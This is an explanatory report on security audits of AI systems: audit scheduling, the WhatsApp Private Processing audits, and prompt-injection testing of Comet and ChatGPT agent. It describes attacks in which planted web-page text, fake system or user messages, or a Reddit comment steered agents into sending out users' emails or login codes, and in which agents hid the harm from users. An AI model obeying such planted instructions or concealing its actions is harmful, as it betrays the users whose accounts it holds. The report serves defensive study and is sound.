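Going from yearly to twice-yearly reviews halves the average time a flaw goes undetected if the reviews stay equally thorough. If the insurer makes room for the extra review by making each one less thorough, and so half as likely to catch the flaw, the average rises from 14 months to 17. Whatever the starting chance of catching the flaw, halving both that chance and the interval between reviews adds a quarter of the original interval to the average, which is three months for a yearly review.

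The twice-yearly reviews can be less thorough than the yearly one and still be worthwhile. Each needs only a 35% chance of catching the flaw to match the yearly review's average detection time of 14 months.

Whether each of two short audits can reach a 35% chance of catching the flaw depends largely on how long the auditor takes to get started. Suppose a ten-day audit has a 60% chance, and every day of testing is equally likely to reveal the flaw. A five-day audit then has a 37% chance, which is more than half of 60% because a long audit has often found the flaw before its later days. Two five-day audits a year would bring the average time to catch the flaw to about 13 months, slightly better than one long audit. But suppose the auditor needs two days each time to learn how the chatbot works, which leaves eight days for testing in the long audit but only three in each short one. If the long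 audit still has a 60% chance, each short one has only 29%, and the average rises to almost 18 months. An insurer with a fixed budget should therefore split its audit only if the auditor can start testing quickly, for example because it kept its notes from January and already has access to the code.

### Flaws that auditors keep missing

The formula's weakest assumption is that every review has the same chance of catching the flaw. In practice, an auditor who missed a flaw once is more likely to miss it again, because the auditor's methods probably don't reveal that kind of flaw.

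Suppose half of the chatbot's flaws are easy to find, with a 90% chance at each review, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average chance at the first review is still 60%. But most of the flaws left after that review are hard ones, so the chance of finding a remaining flaw at the second review drops to about 38%. With six-monthly reviews, the average time until someone finds a flaw is then about 10 months, compared with 7 in the simple version. Any flaws that the auditor's methods can't reveal will stay unfound however many reviews there are.

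Keeping the same auditor saves the insurer set-up time, but changing auditors, or at least the tests, makes hard-to-find flaws more likely to be found. One compromise is to keep the same firm for a few years but have it assign a new tester to each audit and give them the previous tester's notes.

Several other assumptions have a smaller effect on the result. The formula counts only the time until an auditor finds the flaw, so the insurer has to add the time needed to fix it. It leaves out the chance that employees, customers or bug-bounty hunters might find the flaw sooner. It also assumes that flaws appear at random times, but many arrive with a new release. If the insurer released a new refund tool every January, just after the audit, auditors wouldn't review it for almost six months.

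### How quickly attackers use flaws

Attackers can move much faster than any of these averages. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the average "time to exploit" in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers, on average, started using a flaw a week before the software's maker released a patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

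The security company Rapid7 found a similar trend with a different measure. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The first attack may come before the government lists the flaw. Rapid7 also sells products that promise a faster response.

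These figures cover only known flaws that someone exploited in software that many organisations use, so they don't mean that attackers would find the insurer's invoice trick in a week. By Rapid7's count, the number of exploited flaws equalled 0.8% of the number disclosed, up from less than 0.1% a few years earlier. The chatbot's own code is a less obvious target, and attackers can't learn about its flaws from a public announcement.

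However, the chatbot runs on widely used software, for which even the monthly checks in the AI Controls Matrix would be too slow. If attackers are using a flaw before a patch exists, the insurer's best defences are to limit what a break-in can reach, watch for signs of one, and install the patch as soon as it comes out.

AI may speed up attacks further. Kutscher describes malware that queries a language model during an attack to help it avoid detection. Another program, which steals passwords, checked victims' computers for AI tools and used ready-made prompts to make those tools search for useful files. Even so, Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of 2025's breaches and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Its evidence, drawn from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, is a good guide to what its clients experienced in 2025 but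 a weaker one to late 2026, because the models available to attackers have improved.

Slower checks remain useful because many break-ins don't involve a new software flaw. Exploits accounted for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and phone calls in which attackers tricked staff accounted for 11%. Reviewing staff accounts and call-centre procedures every six months could reduce the damage from those calls.

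### Combining scheduled reviews with change triggers and monitoring

The two kinds of evidence point to auditing on several schedules at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It argues that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, surrounding software and users' behaviour all change. Under its plan, auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, in depth at set intervals. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, such as settings.

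This is a proposal, with no measurement of how many more flaws it would catch. Several of the people who proposed it also work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. But the formula supports the basic idea. Suppose the insurer's staff rerun the auditor's saved attacks before every release and catch half of the new flaws before customers see them. If the other half wait an average of seven months under the six-monthly audit, the overall average falls to three and a half months. The insurer would need a full audit every three months to get the same result from scheduled audits alone.

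That estimate is probably too optimistic. The saved attacks would mostly catch flaws that resemble old ones. The auditor would also have found those easily, so the hard ones would be left for the audit. Reruns and monitoring mainly save the auditor from spending expensive days on familiar problems.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. The chatbot's January audit report might state that none of 600 attempts with planted instructions led to a payment, for a named model version, a given system prompt and a $20 refund limit. When the AI developer replaces the model in March, the insurer would mark that result as out of date and rerun the test without waiting for July.

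Amazon has taken a small step in this direction by offering its SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports in a format that software can read, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL* (2026). (SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial accounts.) A bank's software could use the file to check which Amazon services the reports cover and flag any others the bank uses. However, the evidence in the file is no more recent than the evidence in the PDF.

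Monitoring also requires keeping logs long enough for the next auditor to use them. Kutscher describes attackers who stayed inside networks for almost 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. If the insurer did the same, an auditor arriving in July would have no logs from before April and couldn't check whether anyone had used the invoice trick in February. With audits every six months, the insurer should keep its logs for at least that long, and preferably for more than a year, because, judging by the formula, some flaws will probably survive the first review.

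## Two published audits of WhatsApp's private AI processing

In 2025 Meta paid two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to audit the same AI system at about the same time. Both reports are public, so outsiders can see what the auditors found, what Meta fixed and what it didn't. They can also count how many of one firm's findings the other missed. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) describes NCC Group's audit, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) describes the one by Trail of Bits.

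### How the system keeps messages from Meta

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can read them. A model that summarises a group chat needs the readable text, which typically means sending it to a server, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta designed Private Processing to do this work on its own servers without letting its staff read the messages. It promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that "no one except you and the people you're talking to" would have access to them.

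The model runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. An AMD processor generates a key and encrypts the sealed part's memory with it, so an engineer who controls the rest of the computer should see only scrambled data. One sealed machine receives the messages, another runs the model that writes the summary (Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download), and a third runs a model that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The machines that run models also use NVIDIA graphics chips with similar protection.

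A phone can't inspect the software running on a remote server, so it relies on *remote attestation*. Before the phone sends any messages, the AMD chip signs a statement that includes a fingerprint of the software the sealed machine started with. The phone checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with a record signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps a public log of the versions Meta has registered. If Meta added code to copy messages, the fingerprint would change, and phones would not connect unless Meta registered the altered version in the log, where outside researchers could find it.

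An *anonymising relay* hides who sent a request. When a user taps the button for a summary, the phone encrypts the request and sends it to Fastly, another infrastructure company, which removes the phone's internet address and passes the request to Meta. Fastly can tell which phone sent the request but can't read it, and Meta shouldn't be able to tell whose request it is. Without the relay, an insider who wanted one person's messages could tamper with just one machine and send that person's requests to it.

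The auditors had to treat Meta, the company paying them, as the main attacker, whereas the insurer's auditor worried about customers, garages and dishonest employees. One of Trail of Bits' stated questions was whether Meta's engineers could use their access to break the system's privacy guarantees.

### What each firm examined

| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days, including retests | 12 person-weeks, plus 5 person-days of fix review |
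| Dates | First half of 2025 | 3 to 28 February 2025, with fix reviews in April and May |
| Method | Mainly reading source code, with some tests in development environments | Reading code and settings, plus tests on deployed machines |
| Planted instructions for the models | In scope | Out of scope |
| Log filters | In scope | Out of scope |
| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |

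Both audits were white-box. Meta supplied the source code and design documents, and its staff answered questions throughout. Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code.

NCC Group spent almost twice as many days as Trail of Bits and reported fewer findings, but the number of findings is a poor measure of thoroughness. One NCC Group finding covers dozens of protections missing from the sealed machine's operating system, and another auditor might have listed each one separately. NCC Group also assessed seven promises Meta had made about the service, including one that it would keep no messages after producing a summary.

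Neither firm examined the internal systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA. This seriously limits the audits, because the system's anonymity depends on Fastly not helping Meta to identify users, and the public log depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta and owe nothing to WhatsApp's users. Users' protection is that the two companies would damage their reputations if they were caught colluding.

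### Missing checks behind the high-severity findings

In most of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings, the system checked that something was genuine, but the check left out a detail that an insider could exploit. Both firms did their audits before the feature launched, so the following cases concern what could have leaked. Neither firm reported that anyone had used these flaws to read messages.

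One flaw involved a settings file that a sealed machine reads from its ordinary host computer when it starts. The chip's fingerprint covered the sealed machine's software but not this file. Trail of Bits examined the startup configuration and found that the machine accepted whatever the file contained, including settings that could make it run extra code. An engineer with access to the host could have added code that copied users' messages, and phones would still have received an approved fingerprint. Meta now allows only a fixed list of settings and limits each value to 50 characters. The machine also rejects any characters that could act as commands.

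Another flaw was that the sealed machines switched on the protected mode of their NVIDIA graphics chips but never checked that the chips were genuine. Someone with physical access could have installed a device that imitated a protected chip and recorded the messages passing through it. Meta addressed this by using NVIDIA's own software to check the chips' signed reports before the main service starts. Trail of Bits considered this resolved, although Meta had not yet added a way to reject chips whose approval NVIDIA has withdrawn.

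The way phones checked the public log also had a flaw. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including some for testing. Phones checked Cloudflare's signature on a record but not which log the record came from. An engineer could have used a test log that nobody was watching to register a version of the software that copied messages, and phones would have accepted it. Phones now accept records only from logs on a trusted list.

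Meta only partly fixed the fourth flaw. Phones checked that a genuine AMD chip had signed the statement about the software, but they didn't check that the chip belonged to Meta. Researchers have extracted signing keys from AMD chips, and some of those keys are available online. Someone inside Meta's network could have used such a key to make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one, then read the messages sent to it.

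In response, Meta began publishing the identities of its chips in a Cloudflare log and recording each machine's chip when it joins the system, so it can detect a later swap. Meta considers this sufficient and plans a stronger check in a future design. Hess and colleagues disagree, because the process can't fully establish where a chip came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta document who has handled each chip and eventually let outsiders verify its physical security.

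Trail of Bits' tests on real machines revealed problems that code reading could easily miss. In one test, the auditors altered a model file so that it no longer matched its registered fingerprint. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. The written configuration included an instruction that should have prevented this, but Meta's build tool had ignored it. An accountant looking for evidence that the control existed would have found that instruction in the configuration. Trail of Bits rated the flaw low severity.

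### A planted instruction in a group chat

Only NCC Group looked for a WhatsApp version of the insurer's invoice trick. Someone who joins a group chat late can't see the earlier messages, but they can post a message containing instructions for the model. When a member who joined earlier asks for a summary, the model reads those instructions along with the earlier conversation. The summary could then include a link with private details hidden in its address. If the member tapped the link, their phone would send those details to the attacker.

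NCC Group gave this a low overall rating. The other members could see the planted message, the victim had to tap the link, and the model had no tools that could send messages or make payments.

Meta stopped WhatsApp from turning web addresses in summaries into clickable links. The model can still follow a planted instruction, but attackers have lost the easiest way to get information out. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the risk could return if the system starts to read images, because an attacker could hide instructions in a meme and get an unsuspecting member of the chat to share it.

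### What Meta fixed and what it left open

Trail of Bits gave Meta a draft report on 4 March 2025 and checked the fixes in late April and again in late May. The checks took five person-days, or less than an hour and a half per finding. For most of the resolved findings, the auditors named the code change they had checked. Reading code works well for this kind of fix because it shows, for example, whether a phone checks which log a record came from. Checking a fix to the insurer's system prompt would require new attacks.

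Trail of Bits marked 16 findings as resolved, 4 as partly resolved and 8 as unresolved. The resolved findings included all four medium-severity ones and six of the eight high-severity ones. NCC Group marked 16 findings as fixed, 1 as not fixed and 4 as "risk accepted", meaning that Meta had decided to tolerate them.

Seven findings clearly appear in both reports, so the 49 findings describe 42 different weaknesses. These are the 27 that the auditors considered fixed:

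| Area | Weaknesses fixed |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Three ways for Meta's servers to recognise a user: distinctive keys for access tokens, deliberately faulty tokens, and distinctive keys for the relay |
| Proof of hardware and software | Reusable old proofs; outdated chip firmware that could pass as new; log records that never expired; records from the wrong log; connections allowed without a record; failed checks that didn't stop startup; unverified graphics chips; incomplete checks on chip certificates; certificates valid for a year; a fragile key format |
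| Attacks from the host computer | Unchecked settings; false hardware descriptions; unsafe file copying; unneeded input and output ports; unneeded network connections |
| Inside the sealed machine | A model file format that can hide code; missing protection against Spectre, a type of attack that reads secrets through side effects of a processor's work; other missing operating-system protections; a main program with full privileges; an older encryption protocol |
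| Logs, summaries and documents | Two weaknesses in log filters; clickable links in summaries; undocumented connections to NVIDIA |

Fifteen remained open, at least in part:

| Weakness | Rating | Status | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones didn't check that a chip belonged to Meta | High (Trail of Bits), low (NCC Group) | Partly resolved (Trail of Bits), not fixed (NCC Group) | The published list of chips is sufficient for now |
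| Outsiders can't rebuild the software from source code to verify it | High (Trail of Bits) | Partly resolved | Builds are now automatic and traceable, and work continues |
| Phones don't enforce every available AMD protection | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Partly resolved | Meta's current operating system doesn't support the rest |
| Encryption libraries had known flaws | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Partly resolved | Meta updated one; a newer version of the other is too slow, and no relevant attack is known |
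| The app's logs could record sensitive data | Low (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | Code review and limited data collection reduce the risk |
| Fingerprints of private model files ignore file names | Low (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | The files can't run code, and few people can change them |
| The length of an encrypted summary reveals a little about it | Low (Trail of Bits), informational (NCC Group) | Unresolved (Trail of Bits), risk accepted (NCC Group) | An attack would be difficult and reveal little |
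| An insider could narrow down requests by region | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | This gets harder as more people use the system |
| Other data about users could help to identify them | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | Meta has seen no evidence that its logs allow this |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | Meta is working on stronger encryption |
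| Patterns of memory use may reveal words | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | Meta is following the research |
| The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational (Trail of Bits) | Unresolved | Two companies would have to collude |
| A private key is unencrypted inside the sealed machine | Low (NCC Group) | Risk accepted | The key lasts only a short time |
| The software that runs the model lacks some standard protections | Low (NCC Group) | Risk accepted | Extra isolation limits the damage |
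| An intruder could temporarily alter any system file | Low (NCC Group) | Risk accepted | The intruder would already need privileged access |

Most of the open items are minor, and some of Meta's reasons are convincing. An update that slows down the whole service is hard to justify when nobody knows how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Apart from the chips, the most important exception is that outsiders can't rebuild the sealed machine's software from public source code. Researchers can download the software, but without a rebuilt copy to compare it with, they would struggle to spot a small malicious change. Trail of Bits thought that a single engineer could originally have made a change that even Meta's security staff would be unlikely to discover. Meta has tightened its internal controls, which should help its staff catch such changes, but the public still has to take more on trust than the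 designers intended.

"Fixed" can also mean different things. NCC Group had warned that phones would accept old, vulnerable versions of the software indefinitely, and suggested that about a week was a common limit in a similar setting. When it retested on 10 April, Meta had set the limit at 90 days, and NCC Group marked the finding as fixed. In its later fix review, Trail of Bits recorded a limit of three weeks for the sealed machine's software and still recommended a shorter one where possible. The fix for the undocumented connections to NVIDIA was a paragraph in a draft white paper.

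### How the two firms rated the same flaws

| Weakness in both reports | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could give a user a distinctive relay key | Medium | Medium |
| Outdated chip firmware could pass as new | Low | High |
| Phones didn't check that a chip belonged to Meta | Low | High |
| The sealed machine accepted unchecked settings | Low | High |
| Phones accepted records from the wrong log | Low | High |
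| Old software versions never expired | Medium | Informational |
| The length of a summary reveals a little about it | Informational | Low |

The firms gave the same rating to only one of the seven. Much of the difference comes from their scales. Trail of Bits rates severity by the possible harm and rates difficulty separately, while NCC Group combines the two. For example, both firms thought an attack exploiting outdated firmware could do great harm but would be hard to carry out. Trail of Bits therefore rated the issue "high", and NCC Group rated it "low".

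The scales don't fully explain the ratings. NCC Group gave the missing expiry date and the outdated firmware the same scores for impact and ease of attack, yet rated the expiry problem medium overall and the firmware problem low. When describing the impact of the settings file problem, NCC Group mentioned undetected changes to network settings, while Trail of Bits worked out that an attacker could run code.

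One of these audits had eight high-severity findings and the other had none, though both were of the same product. A customer comparing two products therefore can't conclude much from a similar difference between their audits.

### Estimating how many flaws both firms missed

A method called capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many flaws two auditors have missed. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a third of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a third of all the fish.

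Trail of Bits reported 7 of NCC Group's 21 findings, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the system, its 28 findings imply a total of 84. In general, if *m* findings appear in both lists, the estimate is:

21 × 28 / *m*

With *m* = 7, this gives 84 flaws. The firms found 42 between them, so another 42 would have gone unnoticed.

This estimate is very uncertain, partly because *m* itself is uncertain. Seven pairs of findings clearly describe the same weakness, but others overlap only partly. For example, NCC Group criticised certificates that stayed valid for a year, and Trail of Bits criticised a design that let an attacker reuse an old certificate. Counting three such pairs as matches would raise *m* to 10 and lower the estimate to 59. Seven matches would also be a small sample even if all the method's assumptions held. A standard correction for small samples gives an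 estimate of 79, with a standard error of about 18.

The firms' different scopes probably make the estimate too high. Trail of Bits was very unlikely to match NCC Group's finding about planted instructions or its two findings about log filters, because it had excluded those topics from its audit. Without these three findings, the estimate is 18 × 28 / 7, or 72. There may be other exclusions that are harder to count.

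Other problems push the estimate in the opposite direction. The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both firms started from Meta's design documents, and some flaws were easy to spot. For example, the documents called for an expiry check that the code didn't contain, and Meta was already working on it when NCC Group reported it missing. Two auditors will tend to find the same obvious flaws, which raises *m* and makes the system look more thoroughly searched than it was. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither firm's methods could reveal.

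It is also unclear what counts as one flaw, since NCC Group combined dozens of operating-system settings into a single finding. Many findings are only suggestions for improvement, so an estimate of 84 would not mean 84 ways to read someone's messages.

The overlap is more informative than the estimated total. NCC Group reported a quarter of Trail of Bits' findings, and Trail of Bits reported a third of NCC Group's. Only four of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings have a clear match in NCC Group's list, and the unverified graphics chips are not among those four. Both teams were skilled, had the source code and spent months of combined working time on one product. The small overlap strengthens the case for changing auditors from time to time and is a reason to be careful with any claim that a system is secure because one firm has audited it.

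### When the reports came out and how the press described them

Both final reports are dated 26 August 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the web page that accompanies its audit, followed on 27 August. It is less clear when Trail of Bits published its report. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) describes the report as newly published and gives 7 April 2026 as the disclosure date, but that is the date of Trail of Bits' blog post about the audit. The firm's list of reviews, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), places the report in August 2025, and its pages are labelled "PUBLIC". The report probably came out that month and attracted wider attention when the blog post appeared, although the date on the list could be the date of completion.

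The CyberInsider article also states that Meta addressed "all identified issues" before the feature's release. Trail of Bits' final count was 16 issues resolved, 4 partly resolved and 8 unresolved. Meta responded to every open finding, so "addressed" is defensible in a narrow sense, but most readers would take it to mean that Meta had fixed every issue. The headline's "critical flaws" overstates the severity, as the top rating on Trail of Bits' scale is "high".

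In the other audit, NCC Group praised Meta for reaching "the leading edge of what is currently possible" and listed what users still have to take on trust. It set no pass mark, although the headline of CyberInsider's article, *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, suggests there was one. The article itself is closer to the report, since it mentions both the strong privacy protections and the system's dependence on other parts.

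heise online's *Writing Help* gives the total as 49 vulnerabilities, which counts the seven shared weaknesses twice and includes 16 informational findings. It also describes the audits as commissioned to prove that the system is secure. Neither firm claimed to have proved this. NCC Group wrote that no such review "could ever be exhaustive", and Trail of Bits warned against treating its findings as a complete list.

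Meta's promise that nobody else can access the messages is also firmer than the auditors' conclusions. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or kept it afterwards. NCC Group thought attacks on individual users were infeasible as long as Meta didn't collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. Both conclusions depend on AMD's and NVIDIA's protections working, and NCC Group called their track records imperfect. Meta published its promise on 29 April 2025, the day after Trail of Bits delivered its first fix review and more than three weeks before the final one began.

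### Changes since the audits

The auditors finished their last check of the fixes on 23 May 2025. Meta has since revised its white paper on the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in March and October 2026, according to the paper's version history. The revisions don't show how much of the code changed, but the audits don't cover anything Meta added after they ended.

Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system matured, including one of the graphics-chip checks once Meta had finished them, and suggested that these reviews could be narrower than the first. It is unclear whether any outside auditor has since done this work. With audits every six months, three more would have been due by the end of November 2026, and the first of these could have started with the 15 open weaknesses.

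## Security reviews of AI agents: Comet and ChatGPT agent

NCC Group gave the planted message in WhatsApp a low rating partly because the model could only write a summary. An AI agent can also act on what it reads, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms or sending email, often through accounts the user has already logged in to. An attacker who plants an instruction in a page can therefore use those accounts.

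Testers looked for this problem in two products in 2025. Trail of Bits examined Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a user's behalf.

### How Trail of Bits got emails out of Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch, and the audit took place in April 2025, according to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers' threat model divided the product into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer held the browsing history and the cookies that kept the user logged in to websites, while the servers ran the chats and the agent's sessions. The assistant's tools moved data between the two, for example by fetching a page, searching the history or controlling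 the browser. An attacker who could steer those tools could reach the user's private accounts.

The testers did this using only web pages. In each attack, a user asked the assistant to summarise a page, and the assistant collected the user's emails from Gmail and sent them to the attacker's server. The five attacks used four kinds of trick: presenting instructions as guidance on how to summarise the page, and imitating a security check, a system message or a message from the user. In one attack, a fake user message gave "permission" for what a second page then requested.

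Small changes in wording had unpredictable effects. One fake warning contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A fix review that tested only the corrected text would have passed a browser that was still vulnerable to the misspelt version.

Trail of Bits published its account ten months after the test. It explains the tricks, gives five recommendations and quotes Perplexity's security lead, who credits the firm with helping to "close these gaps before launch". It has no severity ratings, fix dates or retest results, so readers learn far less about the repairs than they do from the WhatsApp reports.

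Outsiders soon found similar problems in the released browser. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from Gmail and posted both in reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, so they had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, but their timeline is specific:

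- 25 July 2025: Brave reported the flaw.
- 27 July: Perplexity put in a first fix.
- 28 July: Brave retested and found the fix incomplete.
- 13 August: the attack appeared to have stopped working.
- 20 August: Brave published the details. It later found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Perplexity may well have blocked all five of Trail of Bits' attacks before launch, but Brave's attack likewise began with a request to summarise a page and ended in Gmail. A user told that auditors had found this problem and Perplexity had fixed it would have thought they were safer than they were.

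### How CAISI took over ChatGPT agent sessions

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT agent helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and CAISI then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws in the ordinary software. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

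At first CAISI thought that the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that redirects an agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that tested only the software might have reported only two low-severity flaws.

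OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't specify what it changed, but fixing one flaw is enough to stop an attack that depends on several, and a software flaw is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow planted text. The quick fix is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT agent became harder to hijack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI over the same summer, mainly on safeguards against biological misuse. NIST has confirmed that CAISI's work led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

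| | Comet | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Trail of Bits, hired by Perplexity | CAISI, under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI |
| Threat model | An attacker who controls a web page the user visits | A skilled attacker who combines software flaws with planted text |
| Access | The product before launch; no mention of source code | Early access, then the released product; no mention of source code |
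| Flaw | The assistant followed instructions on web pages | Two software flaws, plus agent hijacking |
| Consequence | Theft of emails | Control of the agent's computer and use of the user's accounts |
| Time to fix | Before launch, with no dates | One business day |
| Published | The tricks, with sample text, after ten months | A summary without technical details, after about two months |

Neither account reports how often any attack worked after the fix.

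### Why a patch doesn't close prompt injection

Meta could completely fix the flaw that let phones accept records from the wrong log, because code applies the same rule every time. Programmers can similarly prevent many database attacks by sending commands and customers' data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command.

A language model normally has no such barrier. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the web page all reach it as text, and it has no fixed rule for which parts to act on, only what it learned from examples. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests tools for detecting prompt injection, says the weakness arises because the model receives conflicting instructions and can't always tell which came from an untrusted source.

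A developer can train a model on a known attack, which makes it less likely to follow similar text. But an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways, and Comet's misspelt warning shows that slight rewording can be enough. Other companies' models have the same weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). All 13 were vulnerable, and some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

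OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*. In December 2025 the company updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its internal testers discovered a new class of prompt injection, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### Comparing the fixes

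Since developers can't rule out prompt injection, remediation consists of making successful attacks rarer and limiting the harm they do.

Narrower permissions are usually the best first step, because they work even when the model follows the attacker's text. An assistant doesn't need Gmail to summarise a Reddit page. If Comet's code had blocked access to other sites during that task, neither Trail of Bits' attacks nor Brave's would have reached the user's email. The drawback is that blocking email access also prevents the assistant from helping with email. Chaikin and Sahib also want browsers to keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident.

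The developer can require the user's confirmation for actions that the agent must be able to take. Chaikin and Sahib want the browser to ask immediately before it sends an email, regardless of what the user approved earlier. This protection weakens if the requests come so often that people stop reading them. It also fails if the agent misdescribes what it is about to do. This is a realistic worry because, in most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harm from the user in its final reply, and participants still succeeded thousands of times. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore fill in the recipient and the amount on the confirmation screen.

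Developers can separate trusted from untrusted text by labelling which words came from the user and which from the page. This takes little effort and probably helps, but two of the tricks that worked on Comet used fake labels. A model can also follow instructions in page text that the developer has labelled correctly. Chaikin and Sahib would therefore treat everything the model produces after reading a page as potentially unsafe, and check its planned actions against the user's request.

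Filters are separate programs that check what the agent reads for planted instructions, or what it does for dangerous actions. According to AINews, Perplexity's filter, BrowseSafe, scored about 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, BrowseSafe would miss about 9 attacks in 100. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that filters and text separation make attacks less likely but don't eliminate any class of them, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. That seems too strict for agents with tight limits. If the insurer's chatbot can pay out only $20 without an employee's approval, an occasional failure costs little.

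Further training makes the model itself harder to fool and doesn't interrupt the user. However, usually only the model's developer can do it, and newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant. In one set of coding tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time without filters, compared with 0.3% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. A company planning to switch from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 would want to rerun its injection tests first.

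### How much risk remained in 2026

In the late 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger, whereas real attackers usually have to guess. But real attackers can send the same text to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost.

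Newer models have done much better against known attacks. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark, and Anthropic published results in September 2026 using 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the models could have had different safeguards running. Fable 5.1 also did worse, at 4.1%, when it controlled a computer through the screen.

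Gray Swan also tested Anthropic's models with an attacking program that improves through practice. It trained the program against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The results put the models in a different order:

| Model, with extended thinking | Known attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: success per attempt, without filters | With filters | Scenarios broken, without and with filters |
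|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 and 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 and 11 of 40 |

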